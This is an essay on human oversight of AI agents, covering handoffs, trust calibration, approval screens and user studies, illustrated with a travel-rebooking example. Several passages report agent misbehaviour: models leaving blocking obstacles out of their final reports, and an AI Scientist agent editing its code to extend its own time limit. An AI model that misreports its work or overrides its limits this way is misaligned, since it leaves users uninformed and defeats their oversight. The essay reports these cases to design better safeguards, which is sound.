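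A driver taking back control can see most of what matters through the windscreen, but someone who returns to an agent also has to work out what happened while they were away, including which files it changed, which sessions are still open and what it told other people. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe five cooperating agents that had to name the two US presidents' birthplaces farthest apart from west to east. They exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words. Reading them at 240 words a minute would take half an hour, as long as Bainbridge's operators might spend preparing to run a plant.

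### What developers do when the work comes back

Software developers already take over agents' work every day. Dhanorkar and Passi interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and found that they rarely watched an agent live, probably because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. Some noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. Correcting an agent partway through was unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

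Developers also found it slow to change code they hadn't written. One wanted a very small change, such as a different font size, and spent "quite a bit of time" understanding the code first. Developers who asked the agent for a correction felt they had to review everything again, because it might have changed other parts too. If a review takes 20 minutes and the agent needs four attempts, the developer spends 80 minutes reading, however small each correction is.

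Developers therefore took shortcuts. They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct, skimmed the agent's explanations, and trusted the agent most on subjects they knew least about. One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding the code "looked legit". Another was more confident when two agents gave similar answers. These shortcuts save time, but tests can miss the same cases as the code, and two agents can make the same mistake.

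Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, like the researchers, and nearly all used agents several times a week. The interviews don't show how people cope when an agent hands back control after working for a day. These developers had trouble with small tasks, so larger ones are unlikely to be easier.

### Errors that survive a look at the result

Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The laboratory's method was to calculate an average for each fly and then average those across the group. The agent used one fly to represent all of them, and its answer passed because that fly happened to move at about the average speed.

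For example, suppose three flies move at 8, 12 and 16 millimetres a second, and the agent uses only the second fly's speed. Its answer of 12 matches the correct average. If it had picked the third fly, its answer would have been a third too high. Someone who takes over after seeing only the correct answer might run the same code on other flies and get a wrong average.

In another task, the agent had to label when a walking fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging. The lead researcher pointed out that the programming language Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame, and the code will still run and produce a plausible graph. The researcher could quickly check for larger errors by seeing whether the left and right legs alternated on the graph, but the legs could still appear to alternate if the labels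 were off by one frame.

A pause button would not have helped in either case, because nobody would have known when to press it. Passi and Singh argue that people can intervene effectively only if they understand the system, can see what it has done and have real control over it. So when the method matters, a handoff has to explain how the agent got its result and include a check that would expose a likely mistake.

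### Keeping people in practice

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing AI agents weakens the skills that oversight requires, and they similarly propose that people who use agents at work regularly do the underlying task without AI. This makes sense for a developer who may have to repair a live system, but less sense for a traveller who changes a flight twice a year.

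One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent takes a series of actions that the person must follow and authorise. The developer interviews support both sides to some extent, because the developers had adapted, but partly by checking less.

People can also stay involved by taking turns with the agent. *CowPilot* (Huq, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that suggests each next step. The user can pause it, reject a suggestion, take a few steps by hand and then return control. In case studies on five websites, people and the agent together completed 95% of tasks, and people performed only 15.2% of the steps.

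Frequent small handoffs may have helped because nobody had to reconstruct hours of work. That would agree with the 1999 experiment, in which people recovered better from failures when they had been carrying out the actions themselves. But CowPilot's users were present throughout, so the result provides little evidence about someone who returns after lunch. The result is also measured in steps, and a person who takes few steps may still spend the whole time watching.

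### The final report as a handoff

When an agent finishes, it hands the work back to the user through its final report. If the report leaves out a problem, the user may not realise there is anything left to do.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

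Suppose the traveller asks the agent to use the loyalty number in a saved document, but the document is missing. The agent books without the number and reports, "Your flight is booked." This is true, but the traveller will lose the points unless they notice the omission. Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants, where automatic controls can compensate for a fault and hide it until it is beyond control. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

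Instructions reduced the omissions in Codex, so a fixed heading for obstacles in every report may also help. "Obstacles: none" is easier to check than silence because a reviewer can compare it with the log. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regularly comparing agents' summaries with the raw records of their actions.

Mitchell and colleagues also warn that training could make reports worse, though they have not measured this effect. If a developer trains an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, the agent may learn to write smooth reports that leave out problems.

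### A handoff procedure

The following procedure draws on this research, though nobody has tested it as a whole.

1. **Stop at a safe point.** The agent should finish or reverse the step it is on, so that the person doesn't inherit a half-submitted payment. A time limit, like a spending limit, needs enforcement from outside the agent. When the company Sakana AI tested its AI Scientist, an agent for automating research, some experiments ran over their time limit. The agent tried to edit the code to extend the limit.
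2. **State what is done, what is not done and what nobody can reverse.** This includes messages sent to other people and any obstacle, even one that the agent got round.
3. **Name the decision needed.** The agent should give the options, the deadline and what it will do if nobody replies.
4. **Let the person check.** The agent should link to outside records, such as the airline's own booking page, and stay paused while the person reads. Like a driver, the person needs more time than the minimum for a first response.
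5. **Confirm who is in control.** Only one of them should be able to change things at a time. When the person hands the job back, the agent should look at the current bookings again, because the person may have changed them.

### A half-finished rebooking

The traveller was going to fly on Wednesday 11 March and stay at a hotel for two nights. They now need to arrive on Thursday and leave on Saturday. They have approved a new flight and the cancellation of the old hotel booking, assuming the hotel has rooms for the new dates.

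The agent buys the ticket and then finds that the hotel is full on Friday night. It still has permission to cancel the old booking, but that booking includes Thursday night, and the hotel might give the room to someone else. The assumption behind the approval no longer holds, so the agent stops before cancelling and sends a handoff message.

| Part of the message | What the traveller reads |
|---|---|
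| **Control** | I have paused and won't book, cancel or send anything until you reply. |
| **Done** | Your new flight leaves at 9:00 on Thursday 12 March and cost $420. Here is the airline's confirmation. |
| **Not done** | Your old hotel booking for Wednesday and Thursday nights still stands. You have no room for Friday. |
| **Can't be reversed** | The ticket is non-refundable. I also emailed your new arrival time to your colleague at 11:42. |
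| **Obstacle** | The hotel is full on Friday night. |
| **Decision** | Should I keep the room for Thursday and find another hotel for Friday, or move both nights to another hotel? Free cancellation ends at 18:00 today. |
| **If you don't reply** | I will leave the old booking in place. You may have to pay for Wednesday, and the hotel may release the room if nobody tells it you are arriving late. |

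The traveller can check the date on the airline's page in a few seconds and doesn't need to read the log to learn that the old room is still theirs. If they reply "keep Thursday", the agent should repeat the instruction, confirm that it is back in control and check that the traveller hasn't already booked a room for Friday. It can then tell the hotel about the late arrival and look for a second hotel.

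If the agent wrote only "Your flight is booked, but I had trouble with the hotel", the traveller might think the old booking was gone and reserve another room for Thursday, or assume the agent was still looking for one.

### Signs of a failed handoff

A handoff has probably failed if any of the following happens:

- **The person repeats finished work.** The traveller books a second room for a night that is already covered.
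- **Nobody does the next step.** The agent is waiting for the traveller, who thinks it is still working.
- **Both act at once.** The traveller cancels a booking while the agent is changing it.
- **The person has to read the log from the beginning or start the job again.** The message didn't tell them enough to continue.
- **The person answers a serious question almost instantly.** They may have responded before they understood the situation, like a driver who grabs the wheel and brakes too hard.
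- **An obstacle appears in the log but not in the report.** The user found out about it late or not at all.
- **The person soon reverses their first decision.** They may have learned something that the handoff message should have told them.

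## Helping users trust the agent the right amount

A traveller who gets a clear message from an agent still has to decide whether to check it. Opening the airline's page every time means the agent saves them less work, but if they never check, they may eventually turn up for a flight on the wrong day. How much checking makes sense depends on how reliable the agent is at this particular job, which the traveller can only estimate.

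### Trust, reliance and calibration

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a booking without checking it. Trust influences reliance but doesn't determine it. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on, or distrust it and use it anyway because the alternative is worse.

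People can trust automation too much or too little. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits.

Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. Lee and See also consider resolution, which is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's ability, and specificity, which is whether that trust is tied to particular functions and moments. Suppose an agent gets 99% of flight searches right, 90% of hotel changes and 60% of refund claims, and all three jobs are equally common. A traveller who expects it to be right 83% of the time on every job is correct on average, but will check too many searches and too few refund claims.

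### Following a robot that has just failed

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people would rely on a robot after seeing it perform badly. A hidden researcher controlled an "Emergency Guide Robot" that led each volunteer to a meeting room. The robot guided half of the 26 people in the main experiment poorly. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes it entering the wrong room and circling twice before it reached the right one.

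While the volunteers read an article, artificial smoke filled the hallway and set off an alarm. When they opened the door, all 26 followed the robot, which was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building, away from the marked doorway they had come in through.

The researchers then tried worse failures on a few more people. Sometimes an experimenter announced that the robot had broken down, and sometimes the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) reports that 27 of the 29 people who had seen the robot fail followed it or stood beside it, as did all 13 who had not seen it fail.

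These people clearly relied on the robot, but it is less clear that they trusted it. Afterwards, 81% said that following it meant they trusted it, though Wagner suspects they inferred this from what they had just done. Many had not noticed the exit sign, so they may not have realised they had a choice. Others said they did not feel in danger, or attributed the smoke to the experiment.

Wagner's team had expected people to abandon the robot, because people had done so in simulations. In one online study, participants could choose to follow a robot guide through a maze, and their character had to escape in time to survive. After the robot failed once, the share choosing to follow it fell by 50%, and stated trust fell by about as much. When the only stake was a $1 bonus for speed, the share fell by just 30%. People said they had lost trust but often kept following, because they thought a bad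 guide was better than none.

Wagner also describes an experiment in which a robot asked strangers to let it into a locked dormitory. Of the 15 people who identified it as a possible bomb threat, 13 let it in. Trust questionnaires can therefore predict behavior poorly. Behavior can also change without a significant difference in trust ratings, as in the tea-order experiment, where people coordinated faster with legible motion.

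### When the failure happens

Trust also depends on when a machine fails. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems*, Desai, Medvedev and colleagues (2012) made a robot less reliable during different parts of a run. These drops in reliability affected people's trust, as well as when and how often they switched between levels of autonomy. People tied their trust more closely to their own actions than to the robot's performance.

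*Impact of robot failures and feedback on real-time trust* (Desai, Kaniarasu and colleagues, 2013) measured trust during the run as well as after it. Early failures lowered trust at the time, but ratings at the end did not show the drop. Trust was also slow to change, so it did not keep pace with changes in the robot's reliability. When the robot showed how confident it was, people changed how they divided control with it, regardless of how much they trusted it.

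A robot can regain people's trust after a failure without apologizing. In an online study by Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, people watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects and predicted whether it would succeed. Their estimates of its reliability fell after failures and recovered once it succeeded again. The recovery is reasonable if the success was at the same kind of task. If an agent books the wrong date and then finds a good restaurant, the user has little new evidence that it will get the next booking right.

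### Showing the user what the robot has inferred

A machine can help people decide when to step in by displaying its guess about what they want. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (Hoegerman, Sagheb and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a robot arm that showed the probability it assigned to each possible goal. In an online study, 25 people watched the start of a movement and chose whether to redirect the arm or let it continue. Ten others steered a real arm with a gamepad. In both studies, people gave significantly fewer inputs when they could see the probabilities.

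Hoegerman and colleagues conclude that people were more likely to intervene when the robot was wrong and to let go when it was right. But their published tests don't separate those two cases and show only that people gave fewer inputs overall. The test of the real arm also treats 30 comparisons from 10 people as independent, which overstates the certainty of the result. Every trial continued until the arm reached the correct goal, so people did not give fewer inputs by accepting the wrong object.

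If people respond to the display, the robot should interpret their inputs differently. In an ordinary model, an input has this cost for someone who wants a particular goal:

cost = change in distance to the goal + size of the input

Hoegerman and colleagues replace the second term:

cost = change in distance to the goal + displayed probability of the goal × size of the input

The reasoning is that someone who wants the fork, and can see that the robot is nearly sure of it, has little reason to push. In this example, the display gives the fork 80% and the spoon 20%. The person makes a push of size 1 that brings the hand 1 unit closer to the spoon and half a unit further from the fork. If the probability of an input is proportional to exp(−cost), the ordinary model raises the spoon's probability to 53%. The new model raises it to 67%, because the person saw the robot's guess and pushed against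 it.

The new system also gradually takes more control while the person isn't using the gamepad. Twelve people tried it on three kitchen tasks and needed significantly fewer inputs in each. But this works only while the person is looking at the display.

### Competent robots get more corrections

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that people watched a good robot more carefully than a bad one, contrary to the researchers' prediction.

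Sixty people supervised a robot arm that tried to put coloured shapes into matching holes, and they could push it onto the right course whenever they saw fit. Each person watched 64 attempts. Without help, the weak robot would have succeeded in 25% of them and the strong one in 75%. The arm's motion was legible, predictable or deliberately unclear.

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Coming failures that people did not correct | 11% | 3% |
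| Coming successes that people corrected anyway | 2% | 10% |

When the motion was legible or predictable, people also stepped in earlier with the strong robot than with the weak one. Wang and colleagues suggest that people held the strong robot to a higher standard and gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt. Tiredness could also explain the difference, since the weak robot needed three times as many corrections. But people missed more corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, which is evidence against tiredness.

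Legibility did not significantly affect how well people predicted success or failure. With only 10 people in each of the six groups, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

The participants stood beside the robot arm, expected extra pay for each success and could see a mistake as it developed. Under these conditions, a competent machine does not necessarily make its supervisor careless. This finding may not apply to software agents, because their users usually see only the result.

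### Plans that look right

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people judge a software agent more accurately when they take part in its work. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six everyday tasks in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or change each action, some could do both and some could do neither.

After seeing the plan, each person said whether they trusted it to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if the person trusted a plan that experts rated perfect, or distrusted a plan that experts did not rate perfect. The table gives the range across the four groups.

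| Task | Original plan | People with calibrated trust in the plan | Correct outcomes without user involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | Flawed | 11–27% | 0% |
| Repay a credit card | Flawed | 3 in 5 rating; 11–21% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Flawed | 3–10% | 44% |
| Set and change alarms | Correct | 80–97% | 95% |
| Book return flights | Correct | 82–90% | 98% |
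| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 75–85% | 6% |

On average, 50–51% of judgements in each group were calibrated. Half of the original plans were correct, so someone who trusted all six would also have scored 50%. Most people trusted nearly every plan, and editing the plans did not make them better at telling correct plans from incorrect ones.

The measure scored people lower for trusting the credit-card plan, although that plan usually worked, and higher for trusting the Japan plan, although the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that broke the user's requirements. The currency task gives the clearest evidence of overtrust. Its plan combined two transactions into one step, so the agent always missed one of them unless someone edited the plan, yet at least 80% of the people who couldn't edit it trusted it.

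Taking part did help with some tasks. Editing raised success on the currency task from zero to between 10% and 13%, and checking each action raised it on the Japan task from about 5% to 23%. But people made the three correct plans worse on average, and taking part increased their workload. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, so its error rates are out of date. A newer agent would write fewer flawed plans, though the flawed ones that remained might look just as plausible.

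People who had used automatic assistants more, and people with a stronger tendency to trust, were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's work was correct. Lee and See describe an older experiment with the opposite result, in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53% of automation failures and the others detected only 19%. Designers therefore can't assume that sceptical or experienced users will catch the agent's mistakes.

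### Asking only at risky moments

Giving users more control doesn't necessarily make them feel more in control. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 people used an agent that spoke for them in a simulated group chat with colleagues or relatives. They gave the researchers real personal information, including things they would not want the others in the chat to know.

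One version of the agent needed approval for every message, and another sent every message without asking. A third asked for approval only when a separate model detected a possible leak. The researchers also varied whether the agent could use all of the person's information, only the non-sensitive parts, or none of it.

People trusted the agent least, and worried most about privacy, when it could use everything. People whose agent asked only about possible leaks reported more trust, less concern and a greater sense of control than those who approved every message. Full autonomy and constant approval produced similar levels of trust and concern.

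Of the people whose agent asked selectively, 68% correctly identified whether it had leaked something, compared with 62% of those who approved every message and 58% of those who could only watch. With about 150 people per group, the six-point difference between selective asking and constant approval could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that trust increased than that oversight improved. Similarly, the choice among four oversight strategies affected trust but did not reliably help people stop problems.

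### Why checking pays less as an agent improves

In this example, a user checks 1,000 outputs from an agent, catching 40% of its errors and wrongly rejecting 5% of its good work. The 40% is an assumption, but it falls between two measured rates. Anthropic's testers rejected 14% of planted dangerous commands, and participants in the third Magentic-UI study caught 13 of 24 wrong answers (54%).

| | Agent that is 95% accurate | Agent that is 99% accurate |
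|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught | 20 | 4 |
| Errors missed | 30 | 6 |
| Good outputs rejected | about 48 | about 50 |
| Checking time per error caught, at one minute per output | 50 minutes | 250 minutes |

About 3 in 10 rejections are justified with the weaker agent, but only about 1 in 13 with the better one. Users of the better agent will therefore keep finding that their doubts were unfounded, and may stop checking.

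Checking is worthwhile when

error rate × share of errors spotted × cost of an error > cost of a check + share of good outputs × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

If a check takes one minute and a false alarm wastes five, checking the 95% agent takes an average of 1 + 0.95 × 0.05 × 5, or about 1.24 minutes. The average time saved is 0.05 × 0.4, or 0.02, times the time an error loses, so checking saves time overall if an error loses more than about an hour. For the 99% agent, an error has to lose more than five hours.

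The better agent is still much safer. It lets through 10 errors with no checking, whereas the weaker one lets through 30 even with checking. But people will probably give a better agent bigger jobs, and each missed error may then do more damage. The share of errors that people spot might also fall as errors become rarer and subtler, or rise if people hold a good agent to a higher standard, as they did with Wang and colleagues' robot.

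### Why software agents are harder to judge

An agent can be much better at one task than at another that looks equally hard to its user. When users weren't involved, the agent in He and colleagues' study booked flights correctly 98% of the time but never completed the two currency exchanges. Someone who tried the flights first would have had no reason to expect the exchanges to fail.

A provider can also replace the model behind an agent overnight, while the user's opinion of the agent stays the same. The new model may be better at most things and worse at a few. For example, someone who had learned to rely on reports from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra would trust its successors slightly too much, because they left obstacles out of their reports more often in two tests. Desai and colleagues found that trust in robots has inertia, and if the same is true of agents, that user may take a while to adjust.

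Fluent writing makes it harder for users to trust an agent the right amount. Lee and See say that people base trust on how well a machine performs, how it works and what its designers meant it to do. A well-written plan looks like evidence of a sound process, but a language model can write just as smoothly when the plan is wrong. In the third Magentic-UI study, a clearer display made people more confident when they missed an error and did not help them catch more errors.

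Finally, users can learn only from the errors they discover. If the 95% agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 tasks and the user discovers only 20, it appears to be 98% accurate. The user might not discover a wrong hotel date until weeks later, after delegating several more trips.

### What might help, and what it costs

Confidence displays are easy to add but hard to get right. The robot studies suggest that people use them, but a 90% rating helps only if the agent is right about nine times in ten when it shows that rating. If the agent is right only 70% of the time, the display would create the overtrust it should prevent. Even accurate ratings may not be enough. He et al. cite an experiment on confidence scores which concluded that calibrating trust did not by itself improve decisions, because people also have to know when their own judgement is better than the machine's.

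Explanations carry a similar risk. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that people in a simulated evacuation were more likely to follow a robot against the movement of the crowd if it explained itself. That is useful when the robot is right, but an explanation that simply makes people comply doesn't calibrate their trust.

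A track record for each kind of task provides the specificity that Lee and See recommend. It might show that an agent got 196 of its last 200 hotel changes right, with the date of the last model update. Collecting enough reliable outcomes is difficult, and one user rarely sees enough of them. After forty cups without a spill, the person at the table can be 95% confident only that the spill rate is below about 7%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 cups without a spill. A provider could pool results from many users, but would have to verify them independently and start again, at least partly, whenever the model changed. The evacuation experiment also suggests that people under pressure may ignore a poor record they have seen for themselves.

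Forced reflection makes the user think before accepting the agent's work. Gaole He and colleagues hoped that editing a plan would make people think critically, but their results don't support this. A narrower task, such as filling in a blank travel date on the approval screen, may work better and takes only a few seconds, although none of these studies tested it.

Wang and colleagues suggest that a highly competent robot might sometimes make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes to discourage needless corrections. This would be a bad idea for a software agent doing real work. The user couldn't tell a deliberate mistake from a genuine one. Also, in Wang and colleagues' experiment, people missed more of the weaker robot's failures.

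Planned checks look the most promising, because they focus on outputs where errors are likely or serious. Suppose 6 of the 99% agent's 10 errors fall among 100 bookings with awkward dates. Checking only those bookings catches 2.4 errors on average and takes 42 minutes per error caught. Checking the other 900 outputs would take more than nine hours per error caught.

The evidence for planned checks comes mainly from Zhang and colleagues' selective agent. Their leak detector raised only 3 false alarms in 2,250 messages, but it missed 61 leaks, about 16% of all leaks. A user who looks only at flagged items will never see the leaks it missed, so a sensible plan also includes checking a few unflagged items chosen at random. The traveller might check the date and price before every payment, and occasionally open a hotel booking that the agent reported as routine.

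## Testing whether a design works

An approval screen that leaves the travel date blank for the traveller to fill in might help them notice a wrong booking, or it might only add typing. Nobody can tell which by looking at the screen, and users' opinions of it are a poor guide. Roboticists have had the same difficulty with motion meant to be clear, and designers of software agents can adapt the roboticists' tests.

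### Guessing what comes next

In the basic robotics test, people guess the goal of an unfinished movement. In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, viewers stopped the video when they felt sure. In *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) stopped it at fixed points instead. Each of 640 people watched one of eight movements by a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects. They saw the first quarter of the movement, then half, three-quarters and all of it, and guessed the object each time. The share of correct guesses measures how legible a clip is without relying on any theory of what makes movement clear.

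Researchers usually test a new planner by comparing its best path with a path from an older one. Comparing ten methods in pairs would take 45 experiments, each typically covering a single movement. Wallkotter and colleagues instead collected people's guesses once for a fixed set of clips, then checked how well ten published legibility formulas ranked those clips.

The formulas' rankings of the clips matched people's results only moderately. Most correlations were around 0.5 in size, on a scale where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The formula that matched best takes people's guesses as an input, so it can't replace asking them. Several formulas tended to rank the clips in the wrong direction. They deduct points for length, but people guess better when they have seen more of the movement.

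In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated movements from one of three angles. The angle affected how often they guessed correctly, but eight of the ten formulas don't account for it. Dragan's legibility score wrongly ranked the straighter movement as clearer. This is weak evidence against the score, because a formula that doesn't account for the angle can only put two movements in the right or wrong order.

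By analogy, a designer who wants a language model to rate how clear an agent's traces are should first collect people's guesses about a fixed set of traces and check whether the model's ratings agree with them.

Different measures of people's performance can also give different results. In the tea-order experiment, legible motion cut coordination time by a third but did not significantly change total task time. Designers have to choose the main measure before they see the results, because afterward they can often find one that improved.

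### How little evidence there is

Of the 195 shared-autonomy papers that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed, 41 had fewer than two participants, which usually meant no user study or an informal demonstration by the researchers. The rest had a median of 10 participants. Some of the small studies used experts, such as surgeons, who are hard to recruit.

The most common measure was the NASA task load index, a questionnaire about how demanding a task felt. Many researchers also invented measures for their own tasks, and the field has no shared benchmark. This makes it hard to tell whether one paper's assistance works better than another's, even when both report an improvement.

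### Five measures for a software agent

| Question | Robotics version | Software version |
|---|---|---|
| Can users predict the next action? | Stop a movement and ask for its goal | Stop the trace before a click and ask what the agent will do |
| How soon do they notice an error? | Time until the person pushes against a wrong movement | Time from when a planted error becomes visible until the user questions it |
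| Do they correct it? | Whether the arm reaches the right object | Whether the final ticket has the right date |
| How long until they resume control? | Time to first steering, then to steady driving | Time to the first correct action, then to a finished task |
| Does reliance follow accuracy? | Whether people let go when the robot is right and step in when it is wrong | Share of right actions accepted, minus share of wrong actions accepted |

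The subtraction in the last row gives a score of zero to a user who accepts everything and to one who rejects everything. Without it, a user who accepts everything would score well whenever the agent is usually right.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports both rates needed for this calculation. In the study, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, and seven were overreach, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who decided on each action separately allowed 94% of the necessary actions and 40% of the overreach, a difference of 54 percentage points.

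People can also fail at several stages of noticing and correcting an error, and *Looks Fine to Me* recorded each stage. Thirty-six people each used a coding agent for six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the check but had a hidden defect in the other two, such as a billing program that ignored refunds. The table shows the results at each stage for the 71 usable attempts at tasks with a hidden defect.

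| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| The person checked something beyond the required check | 65 |
| They checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 40 |
| The check produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| They recognised the defect | 30 |
| They fixed it | 26 |

People fixed two more defects without a targeted check, for a total of 28, or 39%. A measure that counted only whether people checked would have given 92%. The largest loss came from the many people who reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code instead of running a targeted check. In the billing task, a useful test was to make a charge and then an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Suggesting such a test in the display would address a different failure than making the result easier to read.

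### Why confidence and satisfaction are not enough

People in *Looks Fine to Me* rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect. Seeing their results after the first three tasks did not significantly change this. Confidence was also misleading in the third Magentic-UI study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues.

Ratings of control can also mislead. Another group in Yan's study wrote standing rules before the agent started, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They blocked only 40% of the overreach, compared with 60% for people who approved each action, yet they did not rate themselves as reliably less in control. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved two-thirds of the overreach the agent asked about. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rule-writing group, so the comparison was not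 fully randomised.

The programmers' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat useful for comparing the same person's checks, but not for comparing different people. Sixteen of the programmers caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough, on average, for the one they caught.

Review time is also easy to misread. Programmers spent 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a hidden defect and 5.8 when they didn't. A display that halves review time may have made checking easier, or it may have led people to stop early. Only the detection rate can show which happened.

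### Benchmarks with real and simulated users

Most agent benchmarks don't include a user. In *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024), a person and an agent work on the same travel plan, literature review or data analysis, and either can act at any time. The benchmark measures whether they finish, how good the result is, how satisfied the person is and how evenly the two share the initiative. In the version with real users, 99 people took part in 150 sessions. They preferred the joint result to that of an agent working alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of literature reviews.

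The benchmark can also test a design while keeping the agent the same. Shao and colleagues asked 20 professional travel planners to compare free interaction with strict turn-taking. Seventy percent preferred free interaction, though the quality of the plans barely differed.

In *Computer Agent Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), users set their own computer tasks. Two anonymous agents did each task on identical virtual computers, and the user watched both recordings, chose the better agent and judged whether each had done the task correctly. The 2,201 votes, from 1,058 users, produced a ranking that differed from those of standard benchmarks. Correctness influenced the votes most, but people also favoured agents that recovered from mistakes and asked sensible questions. When three people labelled the same 100 recordings, their agreement was moderate to strong. The Arena can help someone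 choose an agent, but it provides little evidence about oversight because its users judge finished work and cannot step in.

Recruiting people is slow, so many researchers use a language model to play the user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared 31 such simulators with 451 people on 165 airline and shop tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. For each feature of behaviour, they calculated

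similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller value) / (simulator's value + people's value)

People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%, for a similarity score of 48 out of 100. An overall index combined such scores with task outcomes and ratings. On this index, the best simulator scored 76, while separate groups of people scored 93 when compared with each other.

Simulators also gave complete details at the start and complained less than people did. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people but in up to 77.8% with a simulator. More capable models did not reliably make more realistic simulators, and a prompt designed to make one simulator more human lowered its overall score.

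Tests with simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. In Collaborative Gym, real people working with the agent finished every task, but with a simulated user the same agent delivered only 74% of travel plans within the step limit. The types of failure were similar with real and simulated users, with a rank correlation of 0.80. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulators made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. Changing the simulator changed an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points. Simulators were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

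Even the definition of success is uncertain. When people reviewed conversations that τ-bench's automatic check had marked as failures, they judged 71% of them successful. The check may have rejected valid solutions, or people may have missed real errors, so a test of oversight needs a carefully verified answer for every task.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with people to see whether the conclusions hold. This is sensible for comparing agents, but a test of a display or an approval screen has to measure whether a person will notice something. None of these comparisons shows that simulated users get bored or overlook a date as people do.

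### How many people a test needs

Suppose users catch 50% of planted errors with the old screen, and the designer wants to detect a rise to 70%. The usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size (the test's power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. When each person sees one error, the number needed in each group is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × p̄ × (1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

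Here p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.7 and p̄, their average, is 0.6. The result is 93 people per group, or 186 in total. Detecting a rise to only 60% would take 387 people per group.

With 10 people per group, the test would detect the rise to 70% only about one time in seven. The observed difference would have to reach about 43 points to count as significant, which is at least double the true improvement. Small studies that report large benefits therefore deserve some suspicion.

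A test needs fewer people if each one provides more information.

| Design | Total people |
|---|---|
| Two groups, one error per person | 186 |
| Two groups, seven errors per person | about 60 |
| Everyone uses both screens, with one error on each | about 77 |

The second row assumes a correlation of 0.2 between one person's results on different errors. The third row assumes that 30% of people catch the error only with the new screen and 10% only with the old one. Yan found a 20-point difference between groups of 34 and 35 people partly because each person faced seven overreach actions.

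The drawback of these savings is that someone who has found one planted error will look for the next. In *Looks Fine to Me*, people fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first round and, after seeing their results, 51% in the second. One participant said they had begun to suspect a trap. Showing the screens in a different order to different people spreads this effect evenly across the screens, but people may still be more alert than they would be at home.

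### A test plan for the blank travel date

The feature under test is an approval screen for flight payments. The old version shows the date on the ticket. The new one asks the user to enter the date and blocks the payment if it doesn't match the ticket. The new screen fails if people copy the date from the agent's last message, so the test has to include that message as users would normally see it.

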